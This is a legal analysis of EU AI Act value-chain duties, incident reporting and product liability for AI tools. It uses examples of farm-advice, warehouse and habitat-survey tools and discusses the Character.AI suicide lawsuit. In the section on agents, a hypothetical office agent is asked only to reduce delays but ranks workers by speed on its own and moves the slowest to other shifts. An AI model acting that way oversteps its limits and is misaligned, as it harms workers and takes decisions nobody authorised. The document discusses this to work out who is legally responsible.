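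A further objection is that the Commission has to add "health and safety requirements" to machinery law, whereas the AI Act's requirements also protect fundamental rights such as privacy and equal treatment. In machinery, safety and rights problems often coincide. For example, a pedestrian detector that overlooks wheelchair users is both discriminatory and unsafe, so machinery law can deal with it. But if a forklift camera works perfectly and records every worker's movements, data protection law may have to deal with that alone.

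On balance, the transfer is defensible for physical accidents if the new requirements are as demanding as the old ones and arrive on time. The loss of Article 25 is harder to defend, because a forklift manufacturer needs information about a model as much as a toy manufacturer does. The Digital Omnibus requires "a level of protection consistent with" the AI Act, and the Commission could cite that phrase to justify adding a similar duty. But the Commission's instructions do not mention such a duty, and a model supplier might challenge it.

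### Where ecological damage fits

Article 1 of the AI Act names environmental protection among its aims, in the same phrase as democracy and the rule of law. The rules for classifying systems hardly mention the environment. The product route depends on danger to health, safety or property, and the listed uses on risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's draft guidelines include democracy and the rule of law in their summary of the Act's aims but leave out the environment.

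As with systemic risk, ecological damage can still count if it also harms something on the list. Herbicide in a stream is a risk to health if people drink the water, and to property if it kills a fish farm's stock. If it kills only wild insects and frogs, it is a risk to neither.

Protecting property is a particularly poor substitute for protecting nature, because wild animals usually have no owner and the owner of a habitat may want to build on it. When the species missed in the survey case loses its habitat, the landowner loses nothing and may gain a building plot.

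The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights calls for a high level of environmental protection, and recital 48 of the AI Act says this should be considered when assessing how severe a system's harm could be. This helps legislators decide which uses to list as high-risk, but it has little effect afterwards, because a use that is not on the list is not high-risk, however severe the damage.

The product route also excludes most purely ecological risks. The European Commission says in its draft that the concept of a safety component may exclude public interests beyond health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the new rule about outside assessments, a machine would not meet the condition if a law required an outside body to check it only for its effect on wildlife.

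The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas and only if they pose risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It could perhaps add another use in water supply, but adding wildlife surveys would require the European Parliament and the Council to create a ninth area.

Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, including serious harm to the environment. But a system that can harm only the environment is usually not classified as high-risk, so its provider has no duty to report that harm.

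### Classifying the three cases

These are the most likely results under the draft guidelines and the law as amended in July. The warehouse system has three rows because its functions raise different issues.

| Tool | Regulated product? | Listed use? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop adviser, as an app | No | No | Not high-risk |
| Crop adviser, built into a sprayer | Yes, but probably without a required outside assessment | No | Probably not high-risk |
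| Warehouse system, assigning staff by availability and permits | No | No | Not high-risk |
| Warehouse system, assigning staff by speed or reliability | No | Yes, worker management | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Warehouse system, directing forklifts | Possibly, as part of the forklift | No | Uncertain; if high-risk, machinery law governs |
| Habitat survey tool | No | No | Not high-risk |

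The crop adviser, an app that answers farmers' questions, is not high-risk because it is not a product under any of the laws in Annex I and farm advice is not a listed use. The number of farms that rely on it does not change this.

If a manufacturer builds the adviser into a sprayer so that the model's answer sets the dose automatically, the danger is greater because the farmer no longer sees the dose before it is applied. The adviser is then part of a machine, and an overdose could harm the crop, the operator or a neighbour. It is therefore probably a safety component, like the AI that selects areas to spray in the European Commission's example.

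The second condition is probably not met, because sprayers are not among the machines that need an outside assessment, and software that chooses a herbicide dose is unlikely to count as a self-evolving system that ensures safety. The sprayer could therefore contain a safety component without being high-risk. If the manufacturer added a learning camera that stopped the spray when it detected a person, the camera could be high-risk, but its requirements would come from machinery law. If the adviser were a safety component of a tractor, its requirements would also come from outside the AI Act.

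EU machinery law already requires manufacturers of pesticide sprayers to assess the risk of unintended exposure of the environment and to let users set the application rate accurately. These rules concern the machine's design, so it is uncertain how far they cover a sprayer that accurately carries out a bad recommendation from software. They still protect streams more directly than the AI Act's classification rules do.

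Whether the warehouse system is high-risk depends largely on how the logistics firm assigns work to staff. Assigning work by availability and forklift permits is not high-risk. Giving the best tasks to the fastest workers is a listed high-risk use, and the profiling rule excludes any exemption. The firm would then have to manage the system's risks to health and safety. If the same system also directs forklifts, those risks should include collisions, so workers could be better protected from forklifts than if the software didn't rank them by speed.

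The forklift function is harder to classify by itself. The software runs on a server, but the European Commission says that a remote service can also be a safety component. If the software failed, it could endanger someone, unless the forklift's own brakes and sensors reliably prevented a collision. But the forklift probably needs an outside assessment only if it has a self-evolving safety system, such as a pedestrian detector that learns. The route planner might then count as high-risk too if the manufacturer designed it and the safety system as one, but probably not if the logistics firm supplies it separately.

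The two routes can also conflict, for example when one system ranks workers and also counts as a high-risk safety component of a forklift. The Digital Omnibus specifies which assessment procedure to follow when a listed use overlaps with a product in Section A, but it does not address overlaps with Section B. Read literally, the Act applies only a few of its provisions to high-risk AI in Section B machinery. A firm could argue that this frees the whole system from the AI Act, including the rules on worker management. A court would probably reject that argument, since adding forklift control to a staff-ranking tool should not reduce the protection of staff. A clear rule would be better, because warehouse software often does both jobs.

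The habitat survey tool falls outside both routes because it is not part of a regulated product and ecological surveys are not a listed use. It would probably still fall outside them if the planning authority ran the tool itself, since the listed uses for public authorities concern matters such as welfare benefits, policing, migration and the courts, and a building permit does not fit any of them well. Recital 9 of the Digital Omnibus mentions tools for assessing applications for public permits, but only as an example of bias in AI systems that are not high-risk. The ecological consultancy therefore has no duty under the AI Act to measure how often its tool misses a protected species, even though the planning authority relies on the result.

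## What must model suppliers and tool builders tell each other, before and after a harm?

If the warehouse system ranks staff by speed, it is high-risk, and the logistics firm will have to document its accuracy and robustness. Both depend largely on a model that another company runs on its own servers. Article 25 of the AI Act is the main rule for getting that company to help. It applies when one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, and when a company builds a high-risk system with parts from outside suppliers.

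The European Parliament and Council tightened the article in July 2026. The final law extends the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and makes breaches punishable. Parliamentary officials wanted both changes, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*. Like the other high-risk rules, these duties start in December 2027 at the earliest.

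### Becoming the provider of someone else's system

Under the current text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, a company takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
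- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

After a rebranding, the companies can divide the duties differently by contract.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the assessed purpose. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. The retailer later uses it to choose employees for promotion as well, feeds it performance and attendance data, and adds a function that analyses videos. These changes are probably substantial. It is less clear whether a modification is substantial if the retailer only applies the tool to more kinds of job, retrains it on the past year's applications or adjusts the scoring in a settings menu. The answer depends largely on how many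 future changes the provider covered in the original assessment.

A system's purpose can change without any technical change. Suppose the logistics firm sells its system for assigning staff by availability and forklift permits, and a warehouse operator starts entering workers' picking speeds so that the slowest get the worst shifts. The operator is now the provider of a high-risk system, even though it hasn't changed the code. It must assess and document the system as if it had built it, which few warehouse operators would expect.

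The one-third compute test is irrelevant here because it determines only who counts as the model's provider. A company can become the provider of a high-risk system without using any training compute.

### What the original provider has to hand over

Once the warehouse operator becomes the provider, the logistics firm is no longer the provider of that specific system. It still has to help the operator comply. The old Article 25(2) required the necessary information, reasonable technical access and other assistance, without further detail. The July amendments specify that, where relevant, this includes:

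- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The item on failure modes is the most useful addition. If the logistics firm knows that its software loses track of a forklift when two managers change the plan at the same time, it has to tell the operator. Annex XII, which sets the minimum information that model providers owe tool builders, requires nothing so specific. But the item on failure modes covers only known failures, so a firm that does little testing will have few to disclose.

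The original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. That is fair to a firm that never wanted its software to rank people, but it can be bad for the workers, because an operator that ignores the ban takes on the provider's duties without the documents. The Act does not specify where the ban has to appear or whether the firm must also block the forbidden use technically. Schnurr asks for guidance on both points.

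Article 25(2) concerns the original provider of an AI system. The logistics firm built its software around a bare model, so it can't use Article 25(2) against the model's supplier. It needs Article 25(4) instead.

### The written agreement

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The new text adds AI models to the original list of what a supplier might provide, which was "an AI system, tools, services, components, or processes".

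Since the amendment, model suppliers can no longer claim that the paragraph doesn't cover them, though it probably covered them already. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), written before the amendment took effect, counted models as components. The old text also excluded general-purpose models from an exemption for open-source components, which would have been pointless if the paragraph had not covered models.

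The Act does not list what the parties must agree on. Schnurr suggests what suppliers could share for each of the requirements for high-risk systems. The examples in the right-hand column apply these suggestions to the warehouse.

| Tool builder's duty | What the supplier could share | What the logistics firm could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Risks it has found, measures against them, scope of its tests | Did the tests include instructions to machines? |
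| Data governance | Type and quality of the data, known gaps | Did the data include the language our staff use? |
| Accuracy and robustness | Average performance, how it varies, what makes it worse | How often does the model depart from a fixed list of answers? |
| Keeping logs | Whether it keeps logs, and the relevant entries | What did the model receive and answer just before the accident? |
| Monitoring after sale | New risks, significant changes, patches | When will a new version replace the one we tested? |

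Advance notice of a new version, in the last row, could have prevented the forklift accident caused by the switch from "occupied" to "in use". The supplier would have to send this notice without being asked, because the logistics firm can't ask about a change it doesn't know about. Requests work better for questions about one particular warehouse, since the supplier doesn't know what matters there.

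A supplier has to share only the information that a tool builder needs to meet one of its duties under the Act. Schnurr suggests that tool builders may ask more about a component that strongly affects the system's risks. A model that directs forklifts would therefore justify more questions than one that only writes a staff newsletter.

Trade secrets also limit disclosure. Article 25(5) expressly protects them under paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention paragraph 4, so protection there has to come from recital 88. For very sensitive information, Schnurr proposes that the supplier inform an authority or a trusted third party instead of the tool builder. He acknowledges that Article 25(4) alone does not currently provide a legal basis for either option. Telling only an authority would protect the secret but would not help the logistics firm repair its software.

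### Suppliers without a direct contract

Many tool builders buy access to a model from a cloud company that did not develop it. If the logistics firm did this, it would have a contract with the cloud company and perhaps none with the model provider. Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the provider of the high-risk system and its suppliers, which suggests that the firm should sign an agreement with each supplier.

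Schnurr considers this unworkable in long chains, because the firm may not know who all the suppliers are. He proposes that each company get information from its direct supplier and pass it on. This would be much simpler, but the model provider's duty to inform the cloud company would then depend on their contract, since Article 25(4) does not cover that relationship.

Services that an AI agent finds by itself are harder still. An agent planning deliveries might look up road closures on a public website that nobody at the logistics firm chose. The website's owner would not know that a high-risk system was using it and would not have signed anything. Free websites are usually not open-source, so the exemption doesn't clearly cover them. The present wording does not exclude them, although it would be sensible to do so.

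### Open-source models

The exemption covers tools, services, processes and components that someone publishes under a free and open-source licence, "other than general-purpose AI models". A volunteer who publishes barcode-reading code therefore does not need an agreement with every warehouse software firm, but a company that publishes a general-purpose model needs one with the provider of a high-risk system, even if the company charges nothing.

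The difference is justified because a general-purpose model usually determines far more of a system's behaviour than a barcode reader does, and its faults can affect every tool built on it. The provider of an open-source model may also be exempt from supplying the information in Annex XII. Without Article 25(4), a tool builder would then have hardly any right to ask that provider questions.

It is unclear how a model supplier and a tool builder would reach an agreement when the builder has only downloaded the model. Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the tool builder concerning the high-risk system. A public licence would probably not meet that condition, so most open-source providers would have no duty. The legislators' exclusion of general-purpose models from the exemption would then make little difference, which is a reason to doubt his reading.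 An open-source provider could instead publish a standard agreement next to its licence for makers of high-risk systems to accept, which would take some work but would not require negotiating with each of them.

As amended, Article 25(4) also lists AI models separately from components, but the open-source exemption mentions only components. On a strict reading, someone who publishes a small specialised model, such as one for recognising pallets, would lose the exemption. This can't be the intention, since the only models the exemption expressly excludes are general-purpose ones.

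### Does a ban on high-risk uses cancel the agreement?

A model supplier might avoid Article 25(4) by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms, although Article 25(4) has no opt-out of this kind, unlike Article 25(2). In his paper on evolving systems, Schnurr thinks it is unclear whether a supplier with an effective ban must still cooperate when a customer builds its product into a high-risk system.

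In the companion paper, Schnurr argues that suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk uses, because businesses should be free to choose their markets. The ban would not help a supplier that knew about and accepted a high-risk use, or that advertised its product for one. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which sells access to models, are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series in which both papers appeared. CERRE states that the research was academically independent, but the proposal would suit suppliers.

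This reading is reasonable as policy, since a supplier can hardly help a customer that hides what it is building. It is weaker as an interpretation of the current law, because legislators rewrote both paragraphs in July and kept an opt-out in only one. A court could easily conclude that they left it out of the other deliberately. Suppliers that rely on a ban are therefore taking a risk, at least where they can see what the customer is doing.

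### General assistants that exclude nothing

A supplier's bans on high-risk uses can also affect how its own system is classified. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft classification guidelines covers general-purpose AI systems, such as a chat assistant sold for all kinds of office work. If the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose. The whole system would then be classified as high-risk, especially if such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

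Suppose a company advertises an assistant "for every team in your business". A warehouse manager could easily ask it to rank pickers by speed, and nothing in the company's documents forbids this. Under paragraph 12, the assistant is high-risk even before a manager tries it. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the website also showed the assistant ranking staff. A provider's limits on use have to be clear, concrete and coherent across all its materials.

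The paragraph applies to systems, so it would not make a model on its own high-risk. It also would not affect a farm-advice assistant, because farm advice is not a high-risk use.

Paragraph 12 is consistent with Article 25(1). If the provider properly excludes high-risk uses and a customer ignores the exclusion, the customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If the provider excludes nothing, it keeps the duties. Providers therefore have a strong reason to exclude as much as they can, since a consistent ban keeps their assistant out of the high-risk category and frees them from the duty to help the customer under Article 25(2). Some will accept losing customers to get these benefits. Schnurr warns that uncertain or excessive duties could lead suppliers to withhold their products from high-risk uses altogether, including valuable ones such as medical treatment.

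### What suppliers' terms have forbidden

In their terms, large model suppliers have often set conditions for risky uses instead of banning them. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including employment, critical infrastructure and product safety components. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy required review by a qualified professional for uses such as employment decisions, but only where consumers would receive the output. Meta's 2024 acceptable use policy for Llama 3.1 prohibited uses that risk death or injury in the operation of heavy machinery. All three companies revise their terms often.

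Terms like OpenAI's would probably not count as clearly excluding high-risk uses. They allow a customer to rank warehouse staff as long as a person reviews the decisions, and human review does not take a system out of the high-risk category. A general assistant sold on such terms could therefore be high-risk under paragraph 12. If the Commission keeps that paragraph, providers of widely used assistants will have to change their terms and advertising or meet the high-risk requirements.

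Meta's wording comes closer to actually banning the model's use for forklifts, but it would not stop a firm from using the model to rank staff. If the warehouse system does both, the ban covers the forklift function, which might injure someone, but not the ranking function, which makes the system high-risk. Meta might then still owe the logistics firm an agreement under Article 25(4), perhaps limited to ranking.

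### Changes that nobody reports

Schnurr points out that a company that modifies another's system does not seem to have a direct duty to tell the original provider. If the modified system has a listed high-risk use, the company generally has to register it in an EU database, but the original provider would have to keep searching that database to find out about the change. It is also unclear whether the original provider has to monitor its customers, which could be impossible for a company with thousands of them.

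This is a minor problem when the modifier knows its legal position, because it then has good reason to ask for the original provider's documents, which it needs. The warehouse operator that starts ranking its staff probably doesn't know that it has become a provider, so it will not register the system, assess it or ask for documents. The logistics firm may see picking speeds appear in its data and would then be wise to call the operator, but the Act does not clearly require it to.

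### Agents that enter a high-risk use on their own

Article 25(1) is written for cases where somebody decides to change a system's purpose, but an AI agent's purpose may change without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose a warehouse manager tells a general office agent to reduce delays on the night shift. The agent finds the picking records, ranks the workers and moves the slowest ones to other shifts. The manager never asked for a ranking, and the provider never sold the agent for managing staff.

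Schnurr considers Article 25(1) poorly suited to such cases and asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the organisation that uses it. Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines would solve part of the problem, because an agent would be high-risk from the start if its provider had not excluded its use for managing staff. If the provider had clearly excluded that use, the warehouse operator seems the better party to hold responsible once it knows about the ranking and keeps using it, because it can remove the agent's access to the records. Before then, it is hard to say that anyone has changed the agent's purpose.

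### Fines and unequal bargaining power

Since July, breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) have carried fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and now also for somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the limit is the lower of the two amounts. The fines apply to "providers and operators". A model provider is a provider under the Act's definitions, but a firm that only sells data may be neither a provider nor an operator, so the fines might not apply to it.

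It is less clear who would fine a model provider. The Commission alone enforces the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, but Article 25 is in the chapter on high-risk systems, which national authorities mostly enforce. A model provider may therefore have to deal with the AI Office about its documentation and with a national authority, such as Portugal's, about its agreement with one customer.

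A small logistics firm has little influence over a large model supplier, which will probably offer it the same standard terms as everyone else, to accept or refuse. Schnurr reads the duty as mandatory, so a supplier within its scope can't make the firm waive it. But the Act gives the firm no quick way to settle a dispute about what is "necessary". Both sides have to sign an agreement, so the firm could be fined for not having one even if the supplier refused.

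The AI Office may publish free, voluntary model terms for such agreements. These would help a small firm see what it can reasonably ask for, but a supplier could still reject them. The possibility of a fine gives the firm more leverage, provided that authorities look first at the party that refused to sign.

### The promised guidelines

Many of these questions are left to guidelines that the European Commission has not yet published. The AI Act requires guidelines on Article 25 but sets no date for them. The Commission's list of planned guidelines, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes one set on responsibilities along the value chain and another on substantial modification. In May, the Commission confirmed in a footnote to its draft on classification that it was preparing the Article 25 guidelines.

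No draft of either set seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Suppliers and tool builders still have a year before the first duties apply, but many contracts they sign now will run beyond that date. A logistics firm that renews its contract this winter would benefit from asking for notice of model changes and access to logs, because the supplier may be less willing to add these terms later.

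### Reporting an accident

After a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to inform the authorities. Suppose the logistics firm first sells its staff-ranking system in 2028, and a forklift under the system's direction injures a worker. Information should then pass upwards as follows:

1. The warehouse operator immediately informs the logistics firm, and then the national authority.
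2. The logistics firm reports to the authority in the country where the accident happened, once it finds at least a reasonable likelihood that its system was a cause. It has at most 15 days from learning of the accident, or ten if the worker dies.
3. The firm investigates, assesses the risk and corrects the fault.
4. The national authority notifies the European Commission.

The model provider is not on this list, though it must report separately to the AI Office under Article 55 if its model has systemic risk. Schnurr notes that Article 73 requires the system provider to cooperate with authorities but places no matching duty on its suppliers. Whether suppliers must help depends on Article 25(4) and, in practice, on what the written agreement covers.

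The provider of a high-risk system only has to keep the logs under its own control, and it usually has no access to those on a model supplier's servers. The logistics firm may therefore know what its software sent to the forklift but be unable to reconstruct everything the model did beforehand. If the supplier deletes its records after 30 days, the firm can't get that evidence by asking for it in the sixth week.

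The supplier may also be the only company that can see a pattern across accidents. Three warehouse operators using software from different firms may each report one strange accident, and only the supplier knows that all three systems use the same version of its model. Schnurr therefore suggests that suppliers should tell tool builders about incidents in other systems that use the same component. The logistics firm could try to include this duty in its agreement.

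An authority that can't get information about the model can ask the AI Office for help under Article 75(3), which the July amendments left in place. The AI Office can enforce access and has 30 days to pass on any information it considers relevant. This helps the authority decide whether the high-risk system complied with the Act, but the logistics firm and the injured worker do not automatically receive the information.

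Article 73 will not require some accidents to be reported, even though the system ranks staff. The high-risk rules, including Article 73, do not apply if the logistics firm sold the same system before December 2027 and has not significantly changed its design. If a forklift's AI is high-risk only as part of a machine, the manufacturer will have to report under machinery law instead, perhaps without any right to the model supplier's help.

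### Who can complain, and to whom

Article 89 lets a tool builder complain to the AI Office about a model provider. Anyone who provides an AI system that contains a general-purpose model can complain, whether or not the system is high-risk. The tool builder must identify the model provider's contact point, describe the facts, name the provisions concerned and explain why it thinks the model provider has broken them. It can also add its own evidence, such as test results.

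The software firm behind the crop adviser could complain to the AI Office if the model's provider had published no usage information at all. It is doubtful whether the AI Office would act on a complaint that a model provider refused to sign an agreement under Article 25(4), because that duty is outside the chapter on models. The safest course is to complain to the national authority as well.

Farmers, warehouse operators and injured workers can't use Article 89 because they don't provide an AI system. But under Article 85, anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to a national authority. An injured worker could do so without knowing which model the system used, but would need some reason to suspect a breach, and the companies hold most of the facts that might show one.

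### National authorities and the AI Office

Article 75 determines who supervises an AI system. The AI Office is responsible for AI in very large online platforms and search engines, and for most systems made by the same corporate group as their underlying model.

| What is at issue | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A tool built on another group's model | National authority |
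| A staff-ranking or farm advice tool from the model provider's own group | AI Office |
| AI related to a regulated product, such as a forklift, from that same group | National authority |
| AI for critical infrastructure, such as drinking water, from that same group | National authority |

A national authority supervises the logistics firm, while the AI Office supervises the model the firm uses. If the model provider launched a competing warehouse system, the AI Office would supervise the part that ranks staff, but a national authority might supervise the forklift part. Two supervisors could then examine the same software after a collision.

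Where the AI Office is responsible, providers report serious incidents to it instead of to a national authority. The Office then passes the information to the country where the provider or its representative is based, which may not be where the incident happened. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months saying whether it will.

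The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and fine its provider. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until a company complies. Little of what it finds would reach the people affected. It must publish the main content of its decisions, but the amended Act gives access to the case file only to the companies under investigation. Rijo reports that under the draft procedural rules even those companies would see the file only through outside advisers.

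### When the tool is not high-risk

Articles 25(4) and 73 apply only to high-risk systems. If the warehouse system assigns staff only by availability and permits, and its forklift function is not high-risk either, the logistics firm has no right to a written agreement on assistance. It can still demand the information in Annex XII and try to negotiate the rest. Article 25 does not require the supplier to announce a new version of the model, even though the forklifts are as dangerous as those in a warehouse where the system ranks staff.

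The firm behind the crop adviser can't demand help from its model's provider either. It has one advantage over the logistics firm, because its downloaded model won't change until it installs a new one. If it finds that the crop adviser recommends wrong herbicide doses, Article 25 doesn't require it to tell the provider. If the error comes from the base model, other farm apps built on that model could keep recommending the same dose.

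The tool builder may still have to tell the authorities. Schnurr points out that the EU's general market surveillance rules cover all AI systems under the Act and require a system provider to inform the authorities if it has reason to believe its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The software firm would therefore probably have to report an excessive dose, unless the dose put only crops or wildlife at risk. The ecological consultancy has no such duty when it learns that its tool overlooks a protected species.

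Schnurr expects serious incidents outside the high-risk categories too, and suggests that companies set up a shared incident database like those in aviation and cybersecurity. Existing AI incident databases rely largely on reports from users. A farm software firm knows more about its errors than its users do, but reporting one would mean telling competitors and customers that its product had recommended the wrong dose. Few firms are likely to do that voluntarily unless the database keeps their names confidential.

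## Who pays when a specialised tool causes damage?

The AI Act gives victims no right to compensation, so the injured warehouse worker has to claim under liability law and meet its conditions.

If the provider of the warehouse system's model never wrote the documentation that Article 53 requires, it may have to pay a fine, but it owes the worker nothing if its model played no part in the accident. A provider can also meet every duty in the Act and still owe compensation, because EU product liability does not depend on fault. The injured person has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless or broke a rule.

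### The new rules on defective products

The EU has had no-fault product liability since 1985. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive (EU) 2024/2853, replaces those rules and settles a long dispute by defining software as a product, whether it runs on a device, in the cloud or as a subscription service. The provider of an AI system counts as the system's manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

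The new rules start next week and cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought forward by one day. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a later substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. A crop-advice tool sold this autumn could therefore come under the new rules if the software firm retrains it in the spring.

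EU countries have until 9 December to put the directive into national law, and several will probably be late. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* reported the first national adoption at the start of the year. By June, according to Jones Day, countries including Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia and Lithuania had published draft bills. Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive*, from about the summer, found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

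Delay matters because a directive can't by itself impose duties on private companies. A worker injured in a country that missed the deadline would have to rely on the old national law, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible, or sue the state for its delay. The national laws will also differ somewhat. Countries may be stricter or more lenient than the directive only where it allows this, but Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that the drafts already diverge on disclosure of evidence, non-material damage and one of the manufacturer's defences.

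### Is a general-purpose model a component?

The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. It doesn't mention general-purpose models, but it defines a component as any item, tangible or intangible, integrated into a product or connected to it. The crop adviser's downloaded model easily fits this definition.

The definition also includes related services, which are digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. One of the directive's examples is the live traffic data in a navigation system. The warehouse system can't plan routes without the model on its provider's servers, so that model is probably a component too.

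A model provider could object that the directive names providers of AI systems, but not providers of models, as manufacturers. It could also argue that parameters are only information, like source code, which the directive does not treat as a product. This argument has some force, since parameters do nothing until other software runs them. But tool builders use a model for what it does when it runs, and it would be odd to count traffic data as a component but not the model that steers the forklift.

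The provider of a model used as a component is liable only if the model was itself defective and made the finished product defective. The logistics firm is liable for the whole product, including the parts it bought, even if the defect came from the model.

If both companies are liable, the worker can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other. If the model provider is outside the EU, the worker may also be able to sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. A representative appointed under the AI Act might count as one.

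Fine-tuning can make a company the manufacturer of the modified model as well. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

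These conditions do not depend on training compute, so the firm behind the crop adviser could meet them even though its fine-tuning used far less than the AI Act's threshold. However, a provider that publishes a model for others to fine-tune has presumably foreseen that they will. Whether the firm meets the conditions makes little difference to a victim, because the firm is already liable as the manufacturer of the app.

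The origin of the defect matters more for the original provider, which is normally not liable if the defect probably did not exist when it released the model. Comparing the base model's answers with the fine-tuned version's would be good evidence of whether it did.

### When the tool's design is at fault

A component manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer.

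In the forklift example, the vehicle failed to stop because an updated model output "in use" instead of "occupied". The model provider would argue that nobody should let a forklift's movements depend on a single word, and it would probably win. Both descriptions were accurate, so the model was probably not defective. The worker would have a much better case against the provider if the new version had labelled an aisle with people in it "empty". Even then, the provider could argue that a safe design would have included independent sensors.

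This defence suits general-purpose models unusually well. A court can examine whether a brake does its known job safely, but a language model has no single job, and the tool builder chooses the prompts, data and safeguards around it. Courts have to consider how the manufacturer presented the product and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. A provider that advertises its model for controlling machinery is therefore more exposed to liability than one that forbids this use, though a warning alone does not make a defective product safe.

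Providers that host their models are also more exposed to liability for defects that arise after release. A manufacturer can't use the timing of such a defect as a defence if the cause was software or an update within its control. The provider of the warehouse system's model therefore remains responsible for defects in later versions.

Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence seems weak for wrong doses, because Reza and colleagues found them by asking models a few hundred questions. Countries may exclude the defence for certain types of product.

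### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known court test of liability further up the AI supply chain is a US case. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. She also sued Google, where the founders of Character Technologies had developed language models, arguing in part that Google had made a component of the app.

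In US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order of 21 May 2025, the judge refused to dismiss the component claim. Under Florida law, a component manufacturer can be liable in either of two situations:

- The component was defective and caused the harm.
- The manufacturer substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, and the integration made the product defective and so caused the harm.

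Garcia alleged that the model behind the app had been "invented and initially built at Google" and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised cloud hardware. At this early stage, the judge had to assume her allegations were true. The judge also let a claim for aiding and abetting proceed, because Garcia alleged that Google's internal research had revealed the dangers of its models.

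Under the order, Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to something Google had made public. The judge also cited an earlier car-seat case, in which co-designing a part with the car manufacturer was not substantial participation.

George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) records that the judge refused to certify an early appeal in July 2025. The parties settled in January 2026, before any court had tested the allegations. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. ABC17 News reported that the settlement included Google, that the defendants had also settled four other cases, and that the terms were not immediately available.

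The case therefore did not decide whether Google had made a component, whether the model was defective or whether it had contributed to the boy's death. Google denied making any part of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. As of early December 2026, there seems to have been no later ruling on a component claim against a separate model provider. Lawsuits over ChatGPT don't raise the same question, because OpenAI makes both the model and the app.

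Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* reads the order as a warning to the whole supply chain, including developers of foundation models. That goes rather far, because Character.AI began inside Google, and Google later licensed its technology and hired back key engineers (Goldman, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). The logistics firm's model provider has no such history with its customer. A claim against the provider would more naturally rest on a defect in the model than on any role in building the warehouse system.

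Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI has since filed for bankruptcy. A small tool builder could also go bankrupt after one serious accident, and the model provider might then be the only party worth suing.

### Free and open-source models

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university publishes a model and a software firm builds it into a crop app, only the firm is liable, even for defects that were in the model from the start.

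Liability is less clear when a company gives its model away. Uploading software to a public repository is not in itself a commercial activity, but charging for it is, and so is collecting personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Many open-weight models come from companies that hope to sell something else, such as cloud services or a stronger model. The directive covers products supplied free of charge in the course of business, which suggests that such a release could be commercial, but the recitals do not make this clear.

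The licence matters too. As under the AI Act, a model whose licence bans certain users may not qualify.

Otherwise the two exemptions differ. A non-profit that publishes a model with systemic risk would have all the duties of a model provider but would probably owe no compensation under the directive. A company that gives away a smaller model to attract cloud customers might have few duties under the Act but face a real risk of liability.

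### Proving that a product was defective

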